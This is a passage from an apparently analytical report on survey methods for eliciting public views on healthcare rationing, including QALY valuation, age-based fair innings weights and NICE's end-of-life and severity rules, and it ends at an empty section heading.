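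The new UK EQ-5D-5L values come from 1,200 participants who said how many years of their own lives they would give up to avoid various illnesses. The values make cancer drugs more cost-effective relative to migraine drugs, but researchers did not ask participants whether that should happen. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that when researchers ask people how the health service should care for the dying, many would rather improve quality of life than extend it. The new values instead shift priority towards extending life. The two findings are consistent because the questions differ, but NICE cannot justify both by saying only that they reflect what society values.

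The scores also depend on how well the interviews go. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) presents an earlier set of values for England, which combined time trade-off with a choice experiment and drew on 996 respondents. The worst possible state scored −0.285 in that set and −0.567 in the new one. NICE declined to use the English values after independent reviewers criticised them. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) lists the complaints that many answers were easy values such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and that some respondents scored a worse state higher than a milder one. The researchers who produced the English values disputed some of this, but both studies used the same questionnaire and sampled largely the same population, so changes in interviewing and modelling probably account for much of the difference.

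### Own health and other people's

If the scores people give to health conditions predicted how they would ration care, an agency would not need to ask them about treating strangers. Peter Ubel and colleagues tested this in 1996, in a study described in Luptakova and Voorhoeve's *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* Suppose a respondent scores life with a debilitating knee condition at 0.5 and untreated appendicitis, which is fatal, at 0. By her scores, curing the knee gains half as much as curing the appendicitis, so she should be indifferent between curing 20 people's knees and saving ten people with appendicitis. Ubel's team asked people whether they were indifferent in such cases, and concluded that individual scores do not match rationing choices. They suggested this was part of the reason Oregon's first list of funded treatments failed.

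They also asked 42 students how many cures of a lesser condition would bring as much benefit as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. When the lesser condition was a harmless cyst that occasionally hurt, 40.5% said no number would be enough. When it was a benign brain tumour that caused debilitating headaches, 4.8% said so. A QALY calculation always produces some number of cures, however trivial the condition. The sample was small, and the question was about total benefit, not whom to treat, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

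In another of Ubel's 1996 experiments, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, people chose between equal access and saving more lives. A fixed budget could buy a cheap bowel cancer test for everyone in a low-risk population, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or a better test for half of them, which would prevent 1,100. Of 568 people called for jury service, 56% preferred the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of the medical ethicists surveyed and 41% of the experts in medical decision-making. Since many of the experts agreed with the public, misunderstanding the numbers probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

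### Offering a way to treat both groups equally

Many surveys force respondents to choose one group of patients over another. Shah, Chapman and colleagues (2015), in *Do respondents completing abstract, hypothetical priority-setting exercises agree with the policy implications*, tested what happens when they don't have to. In an online survey, 300 people considered nine pairs of patient groups. For each pair, they first had to choose one group and were then given the option of splitting the money evenly. The Pharmaceutical Oncology Initiative, an industry body, commissioned the work from the Office of Health Economics.

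An even split was the most popular answer for every pair, chosen by between 52% and 83% of respondents. In the easiest case, the two groups were identical except that treatment would give one ten more years of life and the other five. When respondents had to choose one group, 80% favoured the group with more to gain, but when they could split the money, 83% did so and only 14% gave it all to that group.

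Both results are accurate, but they support different policies. A researcher who reported only the forced choice could say that four in five people want the health service to treat patients where it does the most good. Shah and colleagues base most of their analysis on the forced choices because respondents may use an even split to avoid thinking about a hard decision. That worry is reasonable, but some members of their focus groups defended equal treatment as a principle, arguing that patients with less to gain were no less deserving. A survey needs a follow-up question to distinguish this view from evasion.

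The role that researchers give respondents also affects how many want equal priority. Luptakova and Voorhoeve review a 2007 study by Damschroder and colleagues of two samples of the American public. Respondents compared groups of the same size with conditions of different severity, such as paralysis of all four limbs and numbness in a foot. The share who gave the groups equal priority varied with the wording:

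| How researchers put the question | Share giving equal priority |
|---|---|
| Which group would benefit more | 43% |
| Respondent as a detached evaluator | 32% |
| Respondent as the person making the decision | 21% |
| Reminder that the other group would go untreated | 12% |

The reminder added no new fact, because choosing between the groups already meant that one would miss out. This is therefore a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers even though the facts stay the same. The people who found the questions difficult were the least likely to answer "equal", which suggests that some of the others had not thought very hard. People who were outraged by the idea of rationing were more likely to give that answer, possibly in protest.

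No role that a survey gives its respondents is neutral. A respondent can answer as herself, as a patient with the condition, as an adviser or as the official in charge, and the right role depends on how the agency will use the answer. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked people to advise the director of a health system, because that is close to what the public does in practice. Shah and colleagues told respondents to say how they would prefer the health service to spend its money, not which group they would prefer to be in.

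### Choosing, allocating and describing

For *Estimating societal preferences for the allocation of healthcare resources*, Skedgel (2013) had members of the Canadian public complete either a discrete choice experiment or a task in which they divided a budget between two programmes. With both methods, respondents were willing to give up some total gain in years of life for a fairer distribution, but the results differed in ways that Skedgel attributes partly to the methods themselves. The finding that people will trade some health for fairness therefore seems fairly solid, though exactly how much they will trade is less certain.

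The way patients are described also affects the answers. Researchers often describe them in abstract terms, such as "50% health" for 20 years, so that the name of a disease or a sad story won't sway respondents. Shah and colleagues repeated two of their abstract pairs in more concrete language, giving the patients' ages and describing their symptoms. In one pair, support for the group losing more health in total rose from 60% to 70%. In the other, support for the group with more to gain rose from 57% to 67% when respondents learned that all the patients were 75. Respondents could have worked out a rough age from the life expectancies the survey had already given, but it seems that many had not.

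More people changed their answers than these totals suggest. One third of respondents changed their answer to the first pair and a quarter to the second, and only half kept the same answers to both. Some of this is probably noise, since people do not always repeat an answer even when the wording stays the same. Everyone also saw the abstract version first, so practice may have contributed. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the shift was due to the ages alone.

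Not every change in framing alters the answers. Luptakova and Voorhoeve told some respondents that the health system already paid for treating a fatal disease, expecting this to make them protect that treatment more firmly. The effect was significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.028), but not after the researchers adjusted for respondents' characteristics or excluded those who had misread the information.

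### Would respondents accept the resulting rule?

Even a stable answer about two groups of patients may not support a general rule. Shah and colleagues therefore told respondents what an analyst would conclude from their choices and asked if they agreed. For example, someone who had preferred a smaller benefit for sicker patients read that she appeared to want priority for the very ill. There were three such statements, covering severity, the end of life and age:

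| Statement about | Agreed | Disagreed | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| End of life | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Age | 55% | 21% | 24% |

Only 86 of the 300 respondents (29%) agreed with all three statements. This is less bad than it sounds, because agreeing with all three is a stricter test than agreeing with any one. If agreement with each statement had been independent of the others, about 23% would have agreed with all three. Outright disagreement was also uncommon except on age, where the researchers' inference was weakest. They had assumed that anyone who made the same choice for older and younger patients thought age was irrelevant, but many had probably not noticed the age difference.

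However, the survey made agreement easy by presenting each statement as the researchers' own reading of the respondent's view. In two focus groups totaling 18 people, participants compared opposing statements side by side and departed from the expected answer more often. Some who had refused to put a severely ill group first then endorsed priority for the very ill as a policy. Others objected to vague words, such as "soon" in a statement about patients expected to die soon.

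The most common reservation in the survey was that the right answer depends on the case. This is a problem for an agency, which needs a rule that covers cases nobody asked about. Shah and colleagues advise against drawing general statements from very specific choices, which seems right. An agency could at least show people the draft rule before adopting it.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve tested whether people's choices fit any recognised principle for setting priorities. They recruited a British sample through a paid online panel and analysed 389 responses, after excluding 53 people who did not rank the severity of a toenail infection, paraplegia and a fatal immune disorder as intended.

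Respondents first chose between curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 people of one of the other conditions, or gave the two equal priority. Those who put the fatal disorder first then said how many cures of the lesser condition would be equally good, or that no number would be enough. Everyone answered these questions once for the toenail condition and once for paraplegia.

The principles that health agencies normally use make two predictions. The fatal disorder should come first when the groups are the same size, and a large enough number of lesser cures should eventually outweigh it, even if the lesser condition is a toenail infection. Only 12% of respondents gave answers that fitted both. The other 88% fell into three camps:

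- 33% accepted that enough cures of paraplegia could outweigh saving 100 lives, but thought that no number of toenail cures could.
- 12% put saving lives first whatever the numbers.
- 44% gave answers that fitted none of the principles the researchers considered, mostly because they did not put the fatal disorder ahead of paraplegia even when the groups were equal in size.

Some philosophers have defended the view of the 33%, which is called limited aggregation. This view makes it technically difficult to derive a weight from the answers. In the toenail question, 71% of all respondents said that no number would be enough, so even the median answer is infinite. An analyst could get a finite weight only by dropping most of the sample or assigning those respondents a number they didn't give.

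The 44% are harder to interpret. Luptakova and Voorhoeve had checked severity by asking how difficult each condition is to live with, which differs from asking how bad it is to die of one. One respondent rated the fatal disorder as harder to live with but would have cured paraplegia first, because untreated paraplegia means many more years of suffering. That view is coherent and arguably a judgement about severity. The researchers accept that comparing death with disability may have complicated their results. The survey also took about six minutes on average and involved no discussion. It is good evidence against assuming that people agree with the standard principles, but weaker evidence that nearly half the public rejects priority for the worst off.

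Excluding people whose answers fit no pattern can make the public look more united than it is. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, asked Americans to choose between two programmes seven times. One programme always gave more years of healthy life to the best-off fifth, and the other usually favoured the worst-off fifth, by an amount that varied. The median respondent valued a gain to the worst-off fifth 6.7 times as highly as the same gain to the best-off, and 88% would give up some total health to narrow the gap.

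Those figures cover 1,290 people. Another 774 watched a tutorial, passed two practice questions and finished the survey, but their choices matched none of the 15 patterns the analysts could interpret. The 88% therefore make up about 55% of everyone who finished. Some of the excluded people probably cared about inequality too, but there is no way to tell how many from this exercise.

### Signs that a result is an artefact

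Any of the following is a reason to ask again in a different way before basing a rule on the result:

- Answers pile up at round numbers or at the ends of the scale.
- Many respondents rate a worse state of health above a milder one.
- The mean is many times the median, or exists only because the analyst capped or dropped the answer "no number".
- A majority disappears when respondents can give both groups equal priority.
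- The preferred group changes when researchers use plainer words, assign a different role or replace choosing with allocating.
- The headline percentage leaves out a large share of the people who finished the survey.
- Respondents considered their own health, but the rule will decide between other people.
- Respondents reject the rule when they see it written down.

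## Asking about age and the fair innings argument

The rule on age drew the most disagreement of the three that Shah and colleagues showed respondents. Yet age is hard to keep out of rationing. It has come up in NICE's Citizens Council, American kidney policy and plans for rationing ventilators. A plain QALY count already favours the young in most life-or-death cases, so an agency needs to know whether the public accepts that advantage or wants it to be larger or smaller.

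### Three reasons to favour the young

Someone who would save a 30-year-old before a 70-year-old may think that the younger patient has more years to gain, that she has had fewer years so far, or that she has children to raise and a job to do. These reasons often favour the same patient, but not always:

| Reason | 30-year-old and 70-year-old would each gain 10 years | 30-year-old would gain 5 years, 70-year-old 10 | Baby and 30-year-old would both live to 80 |
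|---|---|---|---|
| More years to gain | No preference | 70-year-old | Baby |
| Fewer years so far | 30-year-old | 30-year-old, unless the extra years outweigh fairness | Baby |
| Social role | Usually the 30-year-old | Depends on the roles and the gains | 30-year-old |

If a survey gives only the patients' ages, respondents could choose the younger patient for any of these reasons. If most choose her because she has more years to gain, and the agency then gives younger patients' QALYs extra weight, it would count those years twice, since the QALY total already includes them. If they choose her because they picture a working parent, the extra weight would also help young people without jobs or children, whom the respondents may not have had in mind.

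Researchers can separate the reasons by giving both patients the same number of extra years and describing them as alike except in age, but respondents don't always accept this. Australians interviewed for *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* thought about what each age group would do with the extra time. One man valued a four-year-old's years more than a 40-year-old's because a child would learn things like tying shoelaces. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* describes a further problem with questions about quality of life. If the patients go on living after the treatment period, respondents may assume that a child will benefit for decades, even when told that the gains are equal.

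### Harris and the threshold

The philosopher John Harris named the fair innings argument in 1985, borrowing the cricket term for a turn at batting, but he supported it only reluctantly. According to *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000), Harris values all lives equally as long as the people living them want to go on, however many years they have left, so a doctor who can save only one of two such patients should normally toss a coin. As a last resort, he would make an exception when one patient has had a full life and the other has not. The younger patient should then be treated, so that both will have had a fair innings.

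On this version, patients aged 30 and 50 have equal claims, however many years each would gain, because neither has reached the threshold. The philosopher Michael Lockwood dropped the threshold and gave priority to whoever had lived less. Harris thought it invidious to prefer someone only slightly younger, but his own version has a similar problem, because a patient just past the threshold loses to one just short of it.

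There is also a difficulty in Harris's view that a life has value because the person living it values it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* points out that people may value their own lives more at some ages than at others. If they do, his own premise could support giving priority to some ages.

### How Williams turned fair innings into weights

Alan Williams wanted a version of the fair innings argument that economists could use. *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997) describes a widespread feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, often put at 70 years, and that anyone who gets less has been cheated. Williams counts the quality of those years as well as their number. He also considers a person's whole life, so a patient who is very ill today may still have had a fair innings.

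Tsuchiya explains how this produces weights. An analyst estimates each patient's expected lifetime QALYs, meaning those already lived plus those still to come without the treatment. If the total falls short of the fair innings, the patient's gains get a weight above 1, and if it exceeds the fair innings, they get a weight below 1. A simple formula that behaves this way is

weight = (fair innings ÷ expected lifetime QALYs)ʳ

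where r measures how much society dislikes inequality in lifetime health. If r is 0, the result is an ordinary QALY count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fair innings is 60 QALYs and r is 1. Without treatment, a younger patient will die having had 30 QALYs and an older one having had 75. Their weights are 60 ÷ 30 = 2 and 60 ÷ 75 = 0.8. Treatment would give the younger patient four QALYs and the older one eight, so the weighted gains are 4 × 2 = 8 and 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The younger patient comes first although she would gain half as much. The older patient would come first only if he stood to gain more than ten QALYs. With r at 0.5, the weights become about 1.4 and 0.9, and the older patient wins by 7.2 to 5.7. (For larger gains, the analyst would have to lower the weight gradually as a patient's lifetime total rose.)

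So the decision depends on r, and Williams wanted the public to set its value. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) imagines two equally large groups with life expectancies of 78 and 73. One policy would give everyone two more years, and another would give four more years to the worse-off group alone. For people who chose the second policy, researchers would reduce the four years to three, and then to two, to see when they switched. Someone who still preferred it at two would be denying the better-off group two years, with no gain to the worse-off group, purely to narrow the gap. Williams expected people to disagree and proposed following the median person, who is always on the winning side of a majority vote.

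The weights depend on lifetime health, which varies with more than age. Tsuchiya notes that a person from a group with good life expectancy gets a lower weight than someone of the same age from a disadvantaged group. This would help poorer patients, which many people would welcome, but it would also tend to give women lower priority than men.

### Planning a whole life

The philosopher Norman Daniels favours some rationing by age without comparing one person's innings with another's. In his prudential lifespan account, people who know the relevant facts divide a fixed and fair amount of health care among the stages of their own lives. According to Tsuchiya's summary, Daniels concludes that they would use it first to reach a normal lifespan, and would give up life-saving treatment beyond that age if resources were too short for both. Most life plans need roughly a normal lifespan, so a prudent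 planner would value a better chance of reaching 75 more than a chance of living on to 95.

Daniels's argument justifies a lasting scheme that everyone lives under from birth, but gives less guidance to a doctor who has two patients and only one treatment. It also depends on what a prudent person would want, and some people might sensibly save more care for old age.

Another philosopher, Daniel Callahan, argued for a similar limit on the grounds that medicine can always delay death a little longer at ever greater expense. He would stop offering life-extending treatment at some age between the late 70s and early 80s, but would always relieve pain.

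The complete-lives view, which Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in 2009, differs from fair innings mainly in how it treats small children. It gives adolescents and young adults priority over infants and old people because they have formed plans and received years of care and education that an early death would waste. *The badness of death and priorities in health* compares such principles using six groups, from 20-week fetuses to 70-year-olds, all of whom would live to 86 if saved. Saving the youngest first favours fetuses, infants and five-year-olds, while a modified version that follows the complete-lives pattern favours 15- and 30-year-olds.

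Weights based on social roles produce a similar curve for a different reason. The original disability-adjusted life year, which the World Bank used to measure the burden of disease, gave a healthy year no weight at birth, the most weight at age 25 and gradually less after that. Its designers reasoned that adults generally support children and the very old.

### The charge of ageism

Harris called QALY maximisation ageist because it favours the young. Fair innings weights are more open to this criticism, and Williams himself concluded that they discriminate against the old more than efficiency requires.

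Grimley Evans (1997), a professor of geriatric medicine at Oxford, rejected both approaches in *The rationing debate*. He accepted that doctors should withhold treatment likely to do a patient more harm than good, which will happen more often with older patients, but he objected to refusing people treatment on age alone. Some 80-year-olds are as fit as much younger people, and an age limit treats each of them as average for their age group. He asked why this should be acceptable for age when almost nobody would accept it for social class or skin colour.

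Grimley Evans also argued that only the person living a life can say when it is complete, and that years are a poor measure of how fair an innings has been. If the quality of those years matters, he argued, a health service ought to turn away the rich and fortunate sooner than the poor. He offered this as a possible reduction to absurdity, but Williams's weights partly incorporate it by counting quality and giving more to people with worse lifetime health.

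The usual reply to the comparison with race is that everyone ages, so a rule that favours 30-year-olds over 70-year-olds can treat everyone alike over a lifetime, whereas one that favours a skin colour leaves some people worse off all their lives. Diederich, Winkelhage and Wirsik (2011) report in *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?* that some German lawyers and philosophers consider age a rather fair criterion for this reason, and also a transparent one.

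This is a good answer to the comparison with race, but it works only if the rule lasts. When a health service introduces an age limit, people who are already 75 lose treatment without having had priority when they were young. The answer also doesn't address differences between people of the same age. And a rule can treat everyone equally over a lifetime and still be a bad one, for example if it denies pain relief to all patients over 70.

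Grimley Evans also objected to using surveys to settle the matter. Researchers usually asked people to choose between two patients without giving them the option of tossing a coin. They would never have accepted a preference for white patients as a basis for policy, so he saw no reason to accept a low regard for the old. Later surveys showed that his complaint about the missing coin toss was justified. His comparison with racial prejudice is harder to assess, because a vote for the younger patient could express either contempt for old people or a belief in fair innings, and most surveys cannot be used to distinguish the two.

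### Forced choices

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, by Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), reports the survey most often cited as evidence of a strong preference for saving the young. The researchers interviewed US households by telephone, including a national sample of 1,000 in 1991, and asked people to choose between two medical programmes of equal cost. One would save 200 people aged 20 or 40, and the other would save a larger or smaller number aged 60. A follow-up question changed the number of 60-year-olds.

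Given a choice between saving 200 people aged 20 and 600 people aged 60, 86% of respondents preferred to save the 20-year-olds. That share fell to 56% when the older group numbered 1,000, and to 40% when it numbered 6,000. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was equal to saving seven or eight 60-year-olds, though saving three would have been enough to save as many years of life. One 40-year-old counted as much as about seven 60-year-olds, though two would have been enough to match the years saved.

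Respondents valued saving one 30-year-old as much as saving eleven 60-year-olds, and the researchers estimated that the preference for saving a life peaks at age 28. The peak suggests that people were thinking about social roles, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a general preference for the young. Only people in the Washington area were asked about 30-year-olds, while the other two age questions came from the national survey, so some of the difference may be due to the samples. Respondents' own ages made no significant difference to the results.

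Cropper and colleagues did not tell people how many years each patient would gain, and their main question did not offer the option of treating the ages equally. In 1997 the economists Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson examined whether the value of a QALY depends on age. Comparing people's trade-offs between lives with the life-years and QALYs at stake is useful because it shows how much of a preference for the young is not explained by the extra years they would gain.

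### When people can decline to choose

Diederich and colleagues asked about age in several ways in a 2009 survey, interviewing 2,031 German adults face to face. When they asked whether it would be justifiable to treat children before everyone else, 73% said yes. But 50% said the same about the elderly, so some people must have said yes to both. Only 25% favoured children but not the elderly or people of working age.

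More specific situations produced no majority for the young:

| Situation | For the younger | Against | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients with a life-threatening illness, one 30 years older | 27% | 39% chose the older patient or a lottery | 34% |
| Casualties of a fire, with too few doctors | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| Patients waiting for a donor kidney | 39% | 51% | 10% |

The researchers also described a health service that would not pay for dialysis for patients aged 65 or over. 61% of respondents wanted an exception for older patients in good general health, and only 19% would have kept the limit for everyone.

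The same people then completed a discrete choice experiment with patients who differed in six ways. Age accounted for 12% of the total influence on their choices, compared with 50% for how ill the patient was. When everything else was equal, they favoured a 43-year-old most, followed by patients aged 25 and 68 and then one in their eighties. In the yes-or-no questions, however, they had given people of working age the least support. The results may differ because "working age" sounds like a privileged group, while a 43-year-old is a particular patient competing with others.

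A French survey comes closest to testing fair innings alone. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Innings*, asked 2,011 people about patients who would live equally pleasant lives and gain the same number of years. In one question, a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old would each live 20 more years if saved. Saving the younger patient means both die at 60, while saving the older one means one dies at 40 and the other at 80. The total number of years lived is the same either way, so a preference for the younger patient suggests a concern for fairness.

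In that case, 41% chose the younger patient, 24% the older and 35% neither. Support for the younger patient reached 56% when the patients were aged 60 and 80, but stayed below half in the other equal-gain questions.

The researchers then varied what the 40-year-old would gain. When she would gain 40 years and the older patient 20, choosing her was better on any view that looks only at length of life, but only 50% of respondents chose her and more than a third had no preference. When she would gain one year and he would gain 20, 18% still chose her and 29% had no preference. Only about 2% of the sample consistently made the choices that would gain the most years in total, while about a quarter consistently supported fair innings.

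Adler and colleagues put the median value of r at about 1.5. In the earlier example, this would raise the younger patient's weight to 2.8 and lower the older one's to 0.7. About two-fifths of respondents showed no aversion to unequal lifespans, which weakens the case for such strong weights. The estimate is also rough, because many people expressed no preference and the survey did not ask them why.

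*Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains* (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller weights in an Australian survey of 2,098 people. The survey used a person trade-off to compare equal gains for patients aged up to 24 and adults of 40 or 55. Among respondents allowed to express no preference, gains to patients aged four to 24 were worth between 1 and 1.3 times as much as gains to adults. For two extra years of life, 45% favoured the younger group, 28% the older group and 27% neither. Extending the lives of babies and two-year-olds counted for less than extending adults' lives, which fits the complete-lives view better than fair innings. But relieving very young children's pain counted for at least 1.2 times as much as relieving adults' pain, so respondents did not simply care less about small children.

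### A vaccine for one 55-year-old or several 75-year-olds

*Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which covered more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Britain, China, Brazil and Uganda. In this person trade-off, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, respondents had to give a life-saving vaccine either to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years each. The researchers also describe the survey in *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, an article for Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

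About two-thirds of respondents chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, they treated about two and a half of the older patients as equal to the younger one. Counting years alone would give three, so respondents gave the younger patient less priority than a health service that maximises years of life would. Fair innings weights would raise the number above three, such as to about three and a half when r is 1.

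In some versions, the researchers also said whether each patient had a job. When both patients or neither had one, respondents valued saving one 55-year-old as much as saving just over two 75-year-olds. The figure rose above three when only the younger patient worked, and many respondents preferred to save the older patient when only that patient worked. People may have been rewarding contribution, or they may have thought that workers needed the vaccine more. Either way, an agency that used the overall average as an age weight would include a judgement about employment in it.

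### Why the surveys disagree

Four of the comparisons show how far apart the answers are. In each case the figure is the number of older patients who count as much as one younger patient:

| Survey | Patients | If only years counted | Respondents' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 20 and 60 | 3 | 7 to 8 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 40 and 60 | 2 | 7 |
| Parra-Mujica and colleagues | 55 and 75 | 3 | 2.5 |
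| Peasgood and colleagues | 4–24 and 40 or 55, with equal gains | 1 | 1 to 1.3 |

The patients' ages probably explain part of this, since a 20-year-old has clearly not had a fair innings and a 55-year-old has had much of one. People who are not told how long a 60-year-old is likely to live may also guess too low. And the American survey is about 30 years older than the others, so attitudes to people of 60 may have changed.

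The form of the question seems to matter at least as much. Peasgood and colleagues cite a review that found people generally supported age priority less when researchers asked about their attitudes than when they had to choose between patients. The German answers vary in a similar way. A person can reject age as a principle and still pick the younger of two patients if they have to choose. When the French and Australian surveys offered a way to avoid choosing, between a quarter and a third of respondents usually took it.

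Even so, some results recur. When both patients would benefit equally, more people favour the younger patient than the older one, unless the younger is a very small child. A large minority refuses to rank patients by age, and few people decide by years of life alone. The German answers on dialysis suggest that a fixed age limit would be less acceptable than giving age a modest weight.

The surveys do not establish how large such a weight should be, or even its direction. An ordinary QALY count gives the young too little priority according to the American figures, but slightly too much according to the 12-country figures. An agency that wanted a number would first have to decide whether a patient's job should count, because in the largest survey that choice changed the answer by more than the difference between the public's average and a simple count of years.

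## Asking about severity and the end of life

Researchers asked the public about age many times without arriving at a number. For dying patients, NICE adopted a rule before most of the surveys that tested whether the public agreed with it. In January 2009, it began giving extra weight to drugs that prolong the lives of people close to death.

### The 2009 rule for dying patients

The rule followed a very public debate over NICE's 2008 decision to provisionally reject an expensive drug, according to Chalkidou's *Evidence and values* (2012). The same year, the Richards report, on patients who pay privately for drugs that the NHS will not fund, urged the health department and NICE to find a way to supply such drugs. Dixon, Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Assessing technologies at the end of life*, point out that this advice rested on "a common perception" of what society values, not on scientific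 evidence, and that the report drew on a highly selective set of views. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, defended the change on the radio, saying that "extra weeks and months can be very special", according to The Independent's *Nice eases cancer drug rationing*.

NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009) sets three conditions for a drug that costs more than £30,000 per QALY:

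- The patients normally have less than 24 months to live.
- Good evidence shows that the drug normally extends life by at least three months.
- The drug is for a small number of patients.

When a drug met all three criteria, the committee appraising it could count the extra months as if the patient were as healthy as a well person of the same age. It also worked out how much extra weight the QALYs would need for the drug to pass. A drug at £45,000 per QALY would need a weight of 1.5. This is an odd way to apply a public value, because the worth to society of a dying patient's QALY should not depend on the drug's price. In practice NICE accepted costs of up to about £50,000 per QALY, which implies a maximum weight of about 1.7.

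Dixon and colleagues explain why the rule had to work through a weight. Other patients lose the same amount whoever gets the drug, so the only consistent reason to pay more is that the benefit is larger. It might count as larger because dying patients value their remaining time more than an ordinary QALY calculation assumes, or because the public wants them to have priority. Dixon and colleagues found 17 studies on how people value short periods of life, but the results were inconsistent, and where the scores were higher, the difference was typically less than 0.03. Raising a score from 0.70 to 0.73 adds about 4% to the QALYs, far less than 70%. The rule therefore needed the second justification, public preference.

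The harm from being wrong about this was considerable. *NICE's new methods* estimates that drugs approved under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gave late-stage cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. The exchange was justified only if a QALY for a dying patient was worth at least 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as a QALY for anyone else.

### What the later surveys found

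Linley and Hughes (2013), in *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria*, asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed budget between two groups of patients who differed in one respect at a time. When one group had 18 months to live and the other 60 months, about two-thirds of respondents gave no extra money to the group closer to death, and the most common answer was an even split. Respondents did favour patients with severe diseases, so the budget-splitting format cannot be the only reason they did not favour patients closer to death.

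Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting Societal Preferences for Weighting QALYs for Burden of Illness*, found almost the reverse. They gave 3,669 people a discrete choice experiment to estimate the effects of being at the end of life, which they defined much as NICE did, and of burden of illness, meaning all the QALYs a patient loses to early death and poor health. Respondents were always more likely to choose a group if it was at the end of life, while burden of illness had a small, inconsistent effect. However, their answers to follow-up questions about their attitudes seemed to contradict their choices.

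A third British survey, with 3,969 respondents, got results closer to those of Linley and Hughes. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2015) reports that people chose mainly by the size of the health gain and that life expectancy without treatment had very little influence.

The same three researchers then reviewed the field (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2018) and found 23 relevant studies. Eight supported extra weight for patients with short life expectancy, 11 did not and four were mixed. The count is only a rough guide, because the reviewers had to decide how large a minority makes a result "mixed", and some of the studies were designed to answer a different question. In one of the 11, respondents chose which of six patients should get a kidney. When they learned that the patient closest to death was also the oldest, none of them chose that patient.

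The review also found little support for a less noticed feature of NICE's rule, that it favored drugs that extended dying patients' lives but not drugs that improved the quality of their remaining time. Only three studies had compared the two directly. Two found that people preferred better quality of life, and one found that they preferred more time.

Most of the drugs that benefited from the rule were for cancer, so some people may have supported it because they see cancer as a special case. Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues (2017), in *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, reviewed 24 studies and found that people do tend to see cancer that way. But only two British studies made respondents choose between health for cancer patients and health for others, and their results conflicted.

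### From the end of life to severity

In 2021 NICE proposed replacing the rule with one for severe illness in general. In its *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021), NICE told the public that there was "no evidence" that society values treatments at the end of life more than others. That claim was too strong, since eight of the 23 studies had found some evidence. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) uses the more accurate phrase "limited evidence".

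NICE also said that the evidence for favouring severe illness was stronger. This is true of severity in the everyday sense, for which Morrell and colleagues found consistent support. But the studies behind this finding defined severity in different ways, and according to Shah and colleagues they typically described it as poor quality of life. NICE's new rule measures severity as the total health a patient stands to lose, including years of life. That is close to what Rowen and colleagues called burden of illness, which had weak public support in their survey.

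The new rule, the severity modifier, came into force in January 2022. It uses two measures of the health that patients lose:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

The QALYs expected with the condition are those a patient would have under current NHS care. Only future health counts, so a 60-year-old who has been ill since childhood scores the same as one who has just fallen ill with the same prospects. The modifier differs here from Williams's version of fair innings, which counts health over a whole life. NICE also discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, so a QALY 20 years from now counts about half as much as one today.

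A treatment gets whichever weight is higher:

| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 | 1 |
| 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.2 |
| At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 | 1.7 |

Suppose that a treatment costs £20,000 more than current care and gains half a QALY, or £40,000 per QALY. Here is how the rule would treat two invented patients, after discounting:

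| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected without the condition | 20 | 5 |
| QALYs expected with it | 2 | 0.5 |
| Absolute shortfall | 18 | 4.5 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Weighted gain | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Cost per weighted QALY | about £23,500 | about £33,300 |

Both patients lose nine-tenths of the health they had left and gain the same amount from treatment. The older patient gets a lower weight only because she had less to lose. Under the £20,000–£30,000 range that applied until April 2026, NICE would normally have approved the treatment for patients like the younger one and refused it for patients like the older one. The older patient's treatment now falls just within the higher range. The new range also raises the most NICE will normally pay for a QALY in the most severe conditions from £51,000 to £59,500 (1.7 × £35,000),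 although the weights have not changed.

The rule does not refer to age, but absolute shortfall depends heavily on it. In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues (2025) examined past NICE decisions with access to the confidential data behind them. Every condition in those decisions with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs affected patients who were under 20 at the start. From the age of about 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left to lose, so older patients can normally qualify only through proportional shortfall. Proportional shortfall tends to be highest for patients of around 60, which offsets some of the advantage to the young.

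### How NICE arrived at 1.2 and 1.7

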